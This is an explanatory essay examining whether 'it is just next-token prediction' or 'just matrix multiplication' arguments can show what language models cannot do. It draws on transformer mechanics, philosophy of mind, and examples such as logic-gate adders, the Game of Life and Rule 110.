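# Judging what neural networks can do when they are built from simple operations

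## What are the simple operations, and what is the dispute about them?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. Its output for a given input depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An automatic procedure called training changes these little by little until the network does well on a chosen measure. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes its replies by repeating that step.

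All sides accept this but disagree about what follows from it. In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper denied in The Atlantic that language models are smart in any recognisably human sense. He said they write by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper quotes him in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 essay in The Argument that opposes this line of thought. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, collects slogans that go with it, such as "glorified autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots", and points out that several began as narrower arguments and became general verdicts. A dismissal here is an argument that a system lacks an ability because it is "just" its operations or "just" its training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. Opponents reply that the same reasoning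 would dismiss any ability of any system, including human beings.

### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. The shortest complete example is probably *microgpt*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in February 2026. Its 200 lines of Python train a tiny transformer on 32,000 first names and then make up new ones. Its tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the start and end of a name. Larger models use word fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) shows that a common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Karpathy's program builds everything from six primitive operations: adding, multiplying, raising to a power, taking a logarithm, taking an exponential, and setting negative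 values to zero.

Suppose the model has reached the second "m" of "emma" and has to give probabilities for the next letter. The "m" is represented by an arbitrary number. The program uses this number to look up a row of 16 numbers, the letter's vector, and adds a second row that encodes the letter's position in the name. Both rows are parameters learned in training.

The next operation is matrix multiplication, which multiplies a vector by a table of weights called a matrix. For each row of the table, the program multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the vector and adds up the products. A table with 16 rows and 16 columns turns 16 numbers into 16 new ones using 256 multiplications.

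Three such multiplications give every letter a query, a key and a value, which are again only lists of numbers. Attention uses them to bring in information from earlier in the text. The program multiplies the query $q$ of the current letter, entry by entry, with the key $k_t$ of each letter so far (its own included) and adds up the products, which gives one score per letter. It turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and with those weights it takes an average of the values $v_t$:

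$$s_t=\frac{q\cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_t a_t v_t$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query, and the formula for $a_t$ is the softmax. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the letter with the highest score supplies two thirds of the average. In *microgpt* four such heads run side by side, each with its own weights. Attention is the only step at which information from earlier tokens can reach the present one. In a model of ordinary English, it separates two senses of a word. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may lose its animal features if "baseball" occurred earlier.

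After attention, a matrix turns the 16 numbers into 64, the program sets every negative number to zero (the nonlinearity, called ReLU), and another matrix turns the 64 back into 16. The program adds the output of attention, and later the output of these steps, to the vector that went into each, so that the input isn't lost. A last matrix produces 27 scores, one per possible next token, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

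The tiny model has 4,192 parameters and does all this in one layer. Karpathy says production models have more than 100 layers and hundreds of billions of parameters, and that some of their parts differ but the overall layout is the same. In IBM's description of one large model, the table of token vectors alone has 50,257 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 617 million numbers.

### The prediction loss

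Training needs a measure of how wrong the probabilities are. For each position in a training text the correct next token is known, because it stands there in the text, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gave it:

$$L=-\ln p(\text{correct token})$$

The loss is 0.11 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.61 when it is 0.01. It is zero when the model is certain of the correct token, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Backpropagation then calculates, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and by how much, and the program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *microgpt* starts at a loss of about 3.3, which is the loss from guessing uniformly among 27 tokens. After 1,000 rounds the loss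 is near 2.37, the same as if the model always gave the correct token a probability of about 9 per cent.

To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs again on the longer sequence. The names it generates include "kamon" and "vialan". Karpathy leaves readers to decide whether any of this amounts to understanding. He says only that the mechanism contains no magic and fits in the 200 lines.

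### From predictor to assistant

Practitioners call this first stage pretraining and the resulting model, which continues documents, a base model. In *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026), Boris the Brave complains that the usual label for language models describes only this stage, although companies put their models through several more before anyone chats with them.

The next stage is instruction tuning, in which engineers replace the web pages with curated conversations where a request precedes a suitable reply, and keep minimising the same loss. In training from human feedback, people judge which of the model's outputs they prefer, and further training makes outputs of that kind more likely. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes a whole solution, the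 program scores it, and training raises the probability of the tokens in solutions that scored well. Models trained this way typically write out a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that they can read back before they answer.

In pretraining, someone else has already written the correct next token. Reinforcement learning has no such token, and the score applies to the finished response. A probability of 0.9 on a word, which in pretraining was a forecast of what a human author had written, is therefore closer to a rule for how often to write that word after reinforcement learning. Lin adds that the later stages alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter to an unchanged model.

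Piper bases her argument on these stages. She installed GPT-2, a base model from 2019, and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with an invented clause about the first president to resign under fire. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it treated the instruction as more text to continue and produced a story about a Mrs. Taylor. Claude, given the same instruction, wrote a poem, though not a very good one. She concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see comes from the work done after the predictor exists, so today's assistants are not simply next-token predictors.

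Her demonstration uses GPT-2, which she concedes is a very weak predictor. Her comparison also changes the size and age of the model along with the stage of training, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the later stages. Keller and Eisenmann report that large models trained only on prediction already generalise to a wide range of tasks, which counts against "almost all".

A reader of the essay objected that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage. Fine-tuning and then hidden prompt text shift the predictions, the reader argued, but nearly all the information is in the base model. Scott Alexander answered the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He grants that prediction shaped the network but argues that the objectors confuse levels, because a process that optimises for prediction need not produce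 a system whose inner workings consist of thoughts about the next token.

### Three claims in one phrase

Piper and her critic are partly talking past each other, because "it is just next-token prediction" and its relatives run together three separate claims.

The claim about operations is that the network multiplies, adds and does a few other simple things. This is true of every transformer at every moment. For example, *microgpt* runs the same steps in its first round of training, when it does no better than chance, as in its last. The claim is also true of networks that play Go, which may be trained without any text.

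The claim about the training objective describes how the model was made: its weights were adjusted to lower the prediction loss. This doesn't settle what the operations are. The first version in Karpathy's own tutorial is also a next-token predictor, but it contains no neural network, only a table that counts how often each letter follows another. Piper is also right that, for a current assistant, the claim covers only the first part of its training.

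Her critic is right that after every stage of training, the model still produces a probability distribution over the next token, and the surrounding software picks one token and runs the model again. But this describes only the form of the output. A program that stored a finished essay and printed it word by word would also produce one token at a time, as does a person typing a letter.

### Levels of description

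In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed what became a standard way to distinguish such claims, arguing that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the computational level specifies what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level specifies the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementational level specifies the physical hardware that carries out the procedure. Marr's example was a cash register. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describes its computation as addition, with the rules that define addition, its procedure as adding the least significant digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds 9, and its implementation as wires and transistors. Each account is true and none replaces the others. A register made of cogs could use the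 same procedure, and an electronic one could add by some other method.

Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), applies the scheme to language models. He takes the computational level to be clear enough (predict the next token) and the implementation to be well understood (matrix multiplications on parallel hardware), but finds the algorithmic level poorly characterised. Keller and Eisenmann divide the levels slightly differently. They hold that the matrix multiplications already define the algorithm that turns input into output, and that the substrate, what the system runs on, is the computer's logic gates. Both papers agree that it remains hard to work out what procedure a trained network follows to solve a particular problem. *microgpt* shows why. Its list of multiplications is the same whatever the weights are, but the weights determine whether the output is a plausible name or a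 jumble of letters. Kelly also warns against inferring the computational level directly from the training objective, which he calls "a constraint on the system, not a description of the system".

### What counts as a capability

Piper also argues from what the systems do. While she drafted her essay, Claude was modifying a video game for her. When the game crashed, Claude found the screenshot of the error, diagnosed the fault and fixed it. The reader who objected to her essay had used a Claude model through a different program to add a major feature to a software project, spent a long time hunting the bugs it left, and at best gained nothing overall. The two reports are compatible because they concern different tasks under different conditions, and neither includes a success rate.

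A capability is reliable success at a specified class of tasks under specified conditions, including cases not met in training. This definition excludes lucky demonstrations and stored answers. It includes the conditions because they can change the result greatly. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gives a language model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin also describes a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources. Doctors who had access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant.

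The definition deliberately leaves out understanding and consciousness. It also distinguishes a model's test score from the ability behind it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) borrow from cognitive science the distinction between performance, what a system shows on a given test, and competence, what its internal machinery enables it to do. A model can do well on a test for the wrong reasons or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

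Millière and Buckner call the inference from "trained to predict tokens" to "can only predict tokens" the redescription fallacy. They also accept that facts available before training sometimes establish what a network cannot do, since mathematicians have proved limits on what certain kinds of transformers can compute. The dismissals should therefore be taken seriously. The question is whether we can work out what a system can do from its operations, its training objective, or the fact that it produces answers one token at a time.

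## Why does "it is just X" prove so little?

Written out in full, the dismissal has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system consists only of simple operations such as multiplying and adding. (Or: training adjusted it only to predict the next token.)
2. Nothing that consists only of such operations, or whose training had only that objective, can have ability C.
3. So the system lacks ability C.

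The conclusion follows if both premises are true. People who argue this way usually state the first premise, which is true of the operations and partly true of the objective, but leave out the second. The second is a much stronger claim because it covers every network that anyone could build from these operations, of any size and with any weights. Nobody can check it by reading a list of operations.

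### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for any argument that a system can't have some cognitive capacity simply because its workings can be described in less abstract, more deflating terms. They hold that such an argument is valid only if it comes with evidence that a system of the kind described inherently can't have that capacity.

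Their example is a piano, which can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers that strike strings. Harmony depends on which strings sound together, and the phrase "hammers striking strings" leaves that out. For the same reason, the phrase doesn't establish that a given piano is in tune, so someone has to play it to find out.

Millière and Buckner list six kinds of evidence about language models: architecture, learning objective, size, training data, behaviour, and the representations and computations that researchers find inside the trained network. The first four are general facts that hold before the model has learned anything, and they often don't settle what it can do. "It is just matrix multiplication" and "it is just next-token prediction" use only the first two.

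### An argument that proves too much

A pocket calculator can add, though the same argument would imply that it can't. It consists only of logic gates, tiny circuits that each turn one or two on-off signals into another, and no single gate can add 47 and 38.

The argument correctly concludes that the calculator can't translate French, but it uses the same reasoning that led to the false conclusion about addition. The first premise doesn't mention ability C, so the conclusion is "no" whichever ability we substitute for C. The argument therefore can't distinguish what a system can do from what it can't.

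Millière and Buckner point out that one could equally deny that brain activity implements cognition, on the grounds that it is a collection of neural firings. The version of the argument about training also has a human counterpart. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself to predict better. Scott Alexander concludes in Astral Codex Ten that a person is a predictor of sense data at whatever level a language model is a next-token predictor. Unlike the calculator example, his comparison depends on predictive coding being true.

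A critic may answer that brains differ from transformers in ways that matter, and that may well be true. But the argument then depends on that difference, not on the word "just", so the critic has to name the difference and explain which tasks it prevents transformers from doing.

### Dismissals that supply the premise

Some versions of the second premise are true. The letter-counting table in Karpathy's tutorial uses only the latest letter to predict the next one, so it gives the same probabilities after "em" as after "tim". Counting more names cannot make its predictions for the end of a name depend on the beginning. "It is just a table of letter pairs" is a good reason to conclude that the table lacks this ability, because the limit follows from the description, but no comparable limit follows from "it just multiplies and adds".

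In *What Do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) looks for a premise of this kind that would apply to transformers. He finds it "too cheap" to say merely that they do linear algebra. That argument undermines itself, since by the same reasoning computers don't really do linear algebra but only operate logic gates, and the other side can always reply that the critic is only sloshing chemicals around.

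Klein's own argument is about format, the way a system organises the information it works on. A set has no order, a list puts its items in a single order, and a graph, such as the branching tree that linguists draw for a sentence, has more structure than any single order can give. Klein thinks cognitive science has established that human language processing needs something richer than a list, and he argues that the transformer's architecture supports list-like processing at best.

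This premise is substantive enough to dispute. Klein explains that programmers build richer formats out of poorer ones, such as a graph out of simple lookup tables, and that any maps in the brain are probably built up the same way from the basic operations of neurons. He therefore has to show that training can't build a graph on top of the transformer's list, which is harder than showing that the transformer starts with a list. He also calls the paper a draft that he isn't entirely happy with, though he stands by the general argument, and he confines it to very simple models. If he is right, transformers have still learned to use language, but by very different means from ours.

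### Justaism

The computer scientist Aaronson, then working part-time at OpenAI, mocked the habit of leaving the premise out as "the religion of Justaism" in a February 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. In his account, believers say GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, function approximator, gigantic autocomplete or stochastic parrot, and conclude that an AI takeover is "justa" science-fiction fantasy.

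Aaronson complains that this confuses the empirical question of whether AI will match people at every task with the philosophical question of whether it will ever "truly think". A person can consistently answer yes to either and no to the other. When someone wrote on his blog that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and learn, he replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilisation.

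The joke works because, for many abilities, a system that consistently appears to succeed does succeed. If a program only seems to have fixed a bug, the bug is still there and somebody will run into it. It is harder to check whether a system has interpreted a sentence, so the joke is no answer to a critic who cares about understanding rather than results.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, the psychologists Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) analyze two forms of what Aaronson called Justaism. In one, people who say "it's just a next-token predictor" assume that a simple objective must produce a simple system. The psychologists respond with an analogy to evolution, and they point out that several leading theories of human cognition also posit simple objectives. If such objectives are too simple to produce cognition, perhaps humans lack it too.

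People who say "it's just a machine" hold that attributing cognition to a machine is inherently a mistake. The most extreme version of this view defines cognition as exclusively human. Hussain and colleagues grant that this is logically valid but think it would hold research back, as it would have done with animals. Scientists learned a good deal about animals by extending concepts such as self-awareness beyond humans. The definition also doesn't settle what machines can do. If only people can "reason" by definition, we need another word for what a machine does when it solves a logic problem, and we still have to find out how often it succeeds.

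Hussain and colleagues exempt two kinds of criticism from the charge. The first is research that documents particular deficits and so describes how far an ability extends. Berglund and others, for example, found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". The second is the theoretical argument that separates the form of language from its meaning, made by the philosopher John Searle and later by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. The exemption is fair, because these critics say what is missing and why. A slogan such as "stochastic parrot" may be shorthand for such an argument, so using it doesn't by itself make a critic guilty of the charge.

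Hussain and colleagues show only that a simple training objective and a mechanical implementation don't rule out cognition in language models. They don't define cognition or argue that the models have it.

### Do the two explanations compete?

In philosophy, a debunking argument undermines the evidence for a belief by explaining how that evidence came about. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) sort debunking arguments about language models by two distinctions. The first is whether the argument appeals to how developers trained the model or to how the model works. The second is whether it is meant to show that a mental explanation of the model's behaviour is unnecessary, because another explanation already accounts for all of it, or that some fact rules out a mental explanation. Together, these distinctions give four kinds of argument.

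| | Superfluity: we don't need the mental explanation | Exclusion: the mental explanation can't apply |
|---|---|---|
| **From training** | The model reports experiences because it learned to predict text full of such reports | Its coherent text doesn't show understanding, because it never learned language among speakers who communicate |
| **From workings** | Its apparent assertions are successful next-token predictions, so we needn't credit it with beliefs | Matrix multiplication happens without a body, and pain requires one |

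The exclusion arguments usually target understanding and experience, and they depend on disputed theories of what meaning or pain requires. People also use the superfluity arguments against plain abilities, as when they say that a model didn't reason its way to an answer but only predicted the next token. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, such an argument succeeds only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the debunking explanation is the better one.

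We can explain why someone reached for a glass by her thirst or by the activity of her nerve cells, and most people see no conflict between the two explanations. Someone who thinks that explaining a language model by its workings conflicts with explaining it by mental states must either accept that the same reasoning debunks human minds or explain why the conflict arises only for machines. Some philosophers accept the first option, arguing that if physical causes are enough to produce an action, a mental cause adds nothing. This is a serious position, but it applies equally to humans, so it can't be used against language models in particular.

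Explanations from training have a different problem, which is that next-token prediction on broad data covers a huge number of different tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. A model can be both predicting and adding, since adding is one way to make the prediction. Remembering the answer is another way, and a sum as common as 2 + 2 hardly requires anything else. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model may fail to learn logic from the examples in its training text, but they argue that nothing in the objective prevents it from learning logic.

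The second condition is that the debunking explanation be better, and to judge that we have to compare what the explanations predict. Suppose a model passes the Sally-Anne test, in which it reads a story where someone moves an object while its owner is away, and has to say where the owner will look for it. The model may have a general ability to keep track of what people believe, or it may have matched the wording to similar stories in its training text. The two hypotheses predict different results when researchers change the story. "It was trained to predict the next token" is compatible with both, so it gives us no reason to expect either result.

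Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, makes this exact. Let $G$ be the general ability, $M$ surface matching and $E$ the fact about training:

$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(M\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid M)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(M)}$$

We know from the start that we are dealing with a language model, so $E$, the fact about its training, has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses. The first fraction on the right is then 1, and the odds don't change. Now suppose the model fails on a reworded story. For illustration, let the probability of such a failure be 0.2 if the model has the general ability and 0.8 if it only matches surface features. If these are the only two options and we began with a probability of 0.3 for the general ability, the failure lowers it to about 0.1.

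Critics can object that they did predict that models would do worse when the wording changed. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction comes from the hypothesis of surface matching, which goes well beyond any fact about the training objective. They are right, but claims of ability can become just as empty. The same paper gives several reasons why a model might have an ability and still fail a test of it, including how the model splits words into tokens and biases like those that lead humans to make mistakes. Each reason is sensible, but if a defender uses one to explain every failure, the claim of ability predicts as little as "it is matrix multiplication" does.

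### More than a next-token predictor?

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why hard-nosed people call a model a "next-token predictor" when they could choose an even lower-level description, such as "number cruncher". They answer that engineers optimised the model to predict tokens, and that a thing gets its function from what its designers optimise it for.

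Functions can change, though. Play-Doh started out as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children began to play with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it better for play. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems hardly to have altered the basic product for that purpose, so on this view it remains just a water displacer. Language models are like Play-Doh, because companies optimise them after pretraining to answer questions and give advice.

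This is a reasonable argument about what to call them. It also holds up against the objection, familiar from the replies to Piper's essay, that the later training only adds a layer to a machine that runs on prediction, since the toy too was still mostly wallpaper cleaner. But it doesn't work as an argument about capability. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber concede that WD-40 is good at lubricating, so a product can be "just" one thing by function and do something else very well. GPT-3 is another example. The original version had only pretraining behind it, yet Millière and Buckner describe how large models of its kind pick up a new task, such as translation, from a few examples in the prompt. Conversely, a company can optimise a model to write medical reports and get one that writes them badly.

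To explain why the label matters, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber remark that if AI systems really were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how they could threaten humanity's existence. That follows only with the missing premise that a next-token predictor can't do very much, which is the point in dispute.

They also argue that we lose explanations if we stop at the label, because knowing how something is put together piece by piece isn't enough to know the structure of the result. For example, a model that answers questions about baseball and one that gives baking advice both predict tokens. That alone doesn't explain why the baseball model can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but can't say how to whisk an egg. They compare the label with the gene's-eye view in biology, which treats genes as the only units on which natural selection acts. Its critics say it misses how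 genes have to work together in a genome.

Someone who likes the label can explain the baseball example by pointing out that one model trained on baseball text and the other on baking text. This accounts well enough for the difference in subject, but not for how good either model is within its subject. For instance, it doesn't show whether the baseball model can work out a total that isn't in its training text. We would have to know what the model learned from the text, and we can't infer that from the objective or the topic. So the argument holds, but for a different reason from the one the example suggests.

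Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's evidence that models have learned such structure is weaker. They treat attention heads as a sign of it, but *microgpt* has all of its heads before it has learned anything. Heads let a model use context, but having them doesn't show what the model has learned to do with it. They end by describing language models as next-token predictors and "token network mapping devices", but a critic could also dismiss models as "just" token network mapping devices.

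### What the critic can reply

Critics often appeal to parsimony, the principle that we shouldn't assume more than we need. They ask why we should credit a model with reasoning if arithmetic and training account for everything it does. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that parsimony decides only between explanations that are equally good in other respects. Matter in motion accounts for everything people do, but people still see a need for psychology, because the physical account can't predict what someone will do and explains it only afterwards.

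Parsimony has more force when the simple explanation is specific. Psychologists who study animals have long followed Morgan's Canon, which treats the less sophisticated explanation of a behaviour as the default until evidence refutes it. Millière and Buckner adapt the rule to language models. Their default is Blockhead, a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds a perfect conversation by looking up replies that a huge team wrote in advance. Millière and Buckner argue that language models do more than this, but they take seriously the worry that models only retrieve stored answers, because neural networks can memorise on a very large scale. In one experiment, networks learned the labels for huge sets of examples even though the labels were random and there was no rule to find.

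Lookup, unlike matrix multiplication, is an alternative to reasoning as an explanation for a right answer. If the model is using lookup, it should do much worse on questions whose answers it can't have stored.

Facts about training do help the critic here. When a student answers a hard question correctly, we don't suspect her of having memorised a large part of the internet. We should suspect this of a system like PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023 that trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of ability in the model than in the student. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model is more likely than the student to answer correctly without the general ability, so a correct answer raises the odds that it has the ability by a factor closer to 1. The answer is still evidence for the ability, though, and testers can restore much of its strength by asking questions that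 the training text can't have contained.

A critic may also say that the burden of proof lies on whoever credits a machine with an ability. Caution is reasonable, because people tend to see thought even in very simple programs. This tendency is now called the Eliza effect, after Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA. Hussain and colleagues agree that we should guard against it, but they also describe an opposite bias. People tend to think of their own minds as exceptional, and studies find that they often prefer a human adviser to an algorithm that does as well or better. Hussain and colleagues' remedy is to specify which form of cognition is in question and the criteria for judging it.

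Grzankowski and colleagues argue that if a conversation partner seems to have a mind, we should assume that it has one unless we have special reason to think the appearance misleading. This default is doubtful for language models, because we have such a reason: training on human conversation would produce human-sounding talk whether or not they had minds. The burden of proof is clearer for capabilities. Anyone who claims that a system reliably does a task needs to supply the tests, and until somebody has run them, we don't know whether it does. Anyone who claims that the system can't do the task needs to supply the second premise.

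Grzankowski and colleagues largely side with the critic in one case, where a model outputs "I feel lonely" to a user. Its training text contains many descriptions of loneliness, and a system that has learned to predict such text will produce them whether or not it feels anything. Training plausibly explains all of this behaviour, and that explanation does compete with the explanation that the model is lonely.

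When a model correctly multiplies long numbers whose products appear nowhere in its training text, the text alone can't explain the answers. A successful explanation must also cover how the model gets from the old examples to the new products, so it will describe a way of multiplying. By contrast, an explanation of how a model learned to write about loneliness can be complete without mentioning any feeling. This doesn't prove that the model feels nothing, only that its report is poor evidence either way. It also doesn't take away the model's ability to describe loneliness convincingly.

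## What do other systems built from simple parts show?

Most dismissals of what neural networks can do rely on an unstated premise about everything that could be built from simple operations, so a single counterexample refutes it. A pocket calculator is a convenient counterexample because the explanation of how its logic gates perform addition is short enough to follow from start to finish.

### Adding with gates that can't add

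A NAND ("not and") gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only when both are 1. The logician Henry Sheffer proved in 1913 that this one operation can express every function of true and false, so engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone.

Adding two binary digits has four cases: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 10, which is how binary writes two. The right-hand digit of the answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Logicians call this function XOR, or "exclusive or". The left-hand digit, the carry, is 1 when both inputs are 1. A single NAND gate computes neither digit. Four of them compute XOR, and a fifth supplies the carry:

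$$M=A\ \text{NAND}\ B,\qquad P=A\ \text{NAND}\ M,\qquad Q=B\ \text{NAND}\ M$$

$$\text{sum}=P\ \text{NAND}\ Q,\qquad \text{carry}=M\ \text{NAND}\ M$$

| A | B | M | P | Q | carry | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the circuit adds 1 + 1, both inputs of the first gate are 1, so M is 0. P and Q each have that 0 as an input, so both are 1, and the sum gate turns two 1s into 0. The carry gate receives M twice and reverses it to 1. The carry and sum digits together read 10, the correct answer in binary.

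Engineers call this circuit a half adder, because it can't take in a carry from the column to its right. A column that takes in a carry needs nine NAND gates. Adding two six-digit binary numbers therefore takes 50 gates, five for the first column and nine for each of the other five. Together these gates can add 47 (101111) and 38 (100110) to get 85 (1010101), although none of them adds on its own.

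The wiring matters as much as the gates. If one wire is moved so that P receives B instead of A, the half adder gives 0 for 1 + 0, even though it has the same parts as before.

### Neurons, Life and Rule 110

McCulloch and Pitts (1943) applied the same reasoning to the brain in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treating nerve cells as units that either fire or don't. In the usual modern version, a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each with a weight of −1, and a threshold of −1. The totals for the four possible pairs of inputs are 0, −1, −1 and −2, so the unit fires unless both inputs are 1. It is therefore a NAND gate, and enough of these units, wired as described above, can add.

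McCulloch and Pitts proved that for any logical expression that meets certain conditions, there is a net that behaves as the expression describes. They also showed that many rival assumptions about how neurons work are equivalent, in the sense that for every net under one assumption, another net gives the same results under the other, "although perhaps not in the same time". Their theorem shows that a suitable net exists, but not that any particular net, such as a given animal's brain, is suitable.

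The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rules include nothing about movement, yet a pattern of five cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Collisions between gliders can serve as AND, OR and NOT gates. Mathematicians have shown that, with the right starting pattern, Life can match a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that runs any program given unlimited memory and time. Somebody has built a pattern that simulates Tetris.

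It follows that no general method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether a given target pattern will ever appear, even if we know the rules and the position of every live cell. Complete knowledge of a system's parts and their arrangement therefore isn't always enough to predict what it will eventually do.

Rule 110 is simpler still. It acts on a single row of 0s and 1s, changing a 0 to 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 to 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Only 256 rules of this type exist. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this one could carry out any computation, and Cook proved him right in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. According to Wolfram Science's *The Significance of Universality in Rule 110*, this was surprising because the only familiar systems that could do so were practical computers, which are complicated, so people expected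 the underlying rules to be complicated too.

The proof depends heavily on the starting row. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a procedure for translating any Turing machine into a row with a central pattern and an endlessly repeating pattern on each side. Moving structures must then collide at exactly the right spacing. In general, certain strings in the translated program must have lengths divisible by six, or the collisions go wrong. A row of only 0s never changes. Cook adds that the simulation was at first thought to need exponentially more time than the machine it imitates, which would make it impractical for long computations. Neary and Woods later showed that polynomial time, which grows far more slowly, is enough.

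### What follows from the examples

These cases show that a system made of simple operations can do a complicated task, but not that a given arrangement of parts has a given ability. A heap of unconnected NAND gates computes nothing useful. Most random starting patterns in Life eventually settle into small still or repeating shapes and a few gliders, and some die out altogether. Answering "it only multiplies and adds" with "a computer is only gates" therefore removes an objection to the network's ability but gives no evidence that the network has it.

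Some sets of parts do rule out certain abilities. AND and OR gates can't produce XOR, however many are connected. Changing an input of either gate from 0 to 1 never changes its output from 1 to 0, and the same is true of any circuit made only of these gates. But XOR's output must change from 1 to 0 when its inputs change from 1 and 0 to 1 and 1. "It's just AND and OR gates" is therefore a good reason to think that a circuit can't add binary digits. Mathematicians have used the same kind of argument to prove limits on certain transformers.

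Universality also assumes resources that no real machine has. Life's grid and Rule 110's row are infinite, and the proofs allow as many steps as the computation needs. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and does a limited amount of work for each token, so a task that its operations can perform in general can still be too large for a particular network.

### Designed circuits and trained networks

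A critic can still object that a circuit is a poor model for a neural network. Engineers arrange a circuit's gates to meet a specification, in this case the rules of binary addition. They can check a half adder on all four possible inputs and the six-column adder on all 4,096 pairs of numbers. For longer numbers, they can reason from the wiring, since every column after the first works the same way.

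A network's weights come from training, and nobody writes a specification for them. We can often specify the task and check whether the network's sums are right. But even if it gets 1,000 sums right, we have no labelled wiring diagram from which to prove that it will get the next one right. The adder analogy supports the possibility that a network can add, but it doesn't show that the network would be as reliable as an adder.

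The comparison with a heap of gates is misleading in the other direction because it ignores training, which keeps the changes that improve prediction. No such process has selected a random pattern in the Game of Life. A trained network is neither a designed circuit nor a random collection of parts, so we can't judge how well it works from either analogy.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) adds another difference, between "knowledge-out" and "knowledge-in" systems. In the knowledge-out systems of physics and chemistry, complex structure can arise from simple interactions between simple elements. Organisms, brains, economies and language models are knowledge-in systems, which draw much of their structure from a complex environment. For a language model, that environment is mainly its training text. This reliance on text makes it less mysterious that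 a few simple operations can support so many skills, but it also gives the critic more reason to suspect memorisation.

### What "emergent" means

People often describe the abilities of large systems as emergent, and they don't all mean the same thing.

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepts that ordinary matter obeys a small set of fundamental laws, but denies that we could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. The sciences form a rough hierarchy in which the objects of chemistry, for example, obey the laws of physics. He argues that a science is still not just an applied version of the one below it, because each level needs its own concepts and laws.

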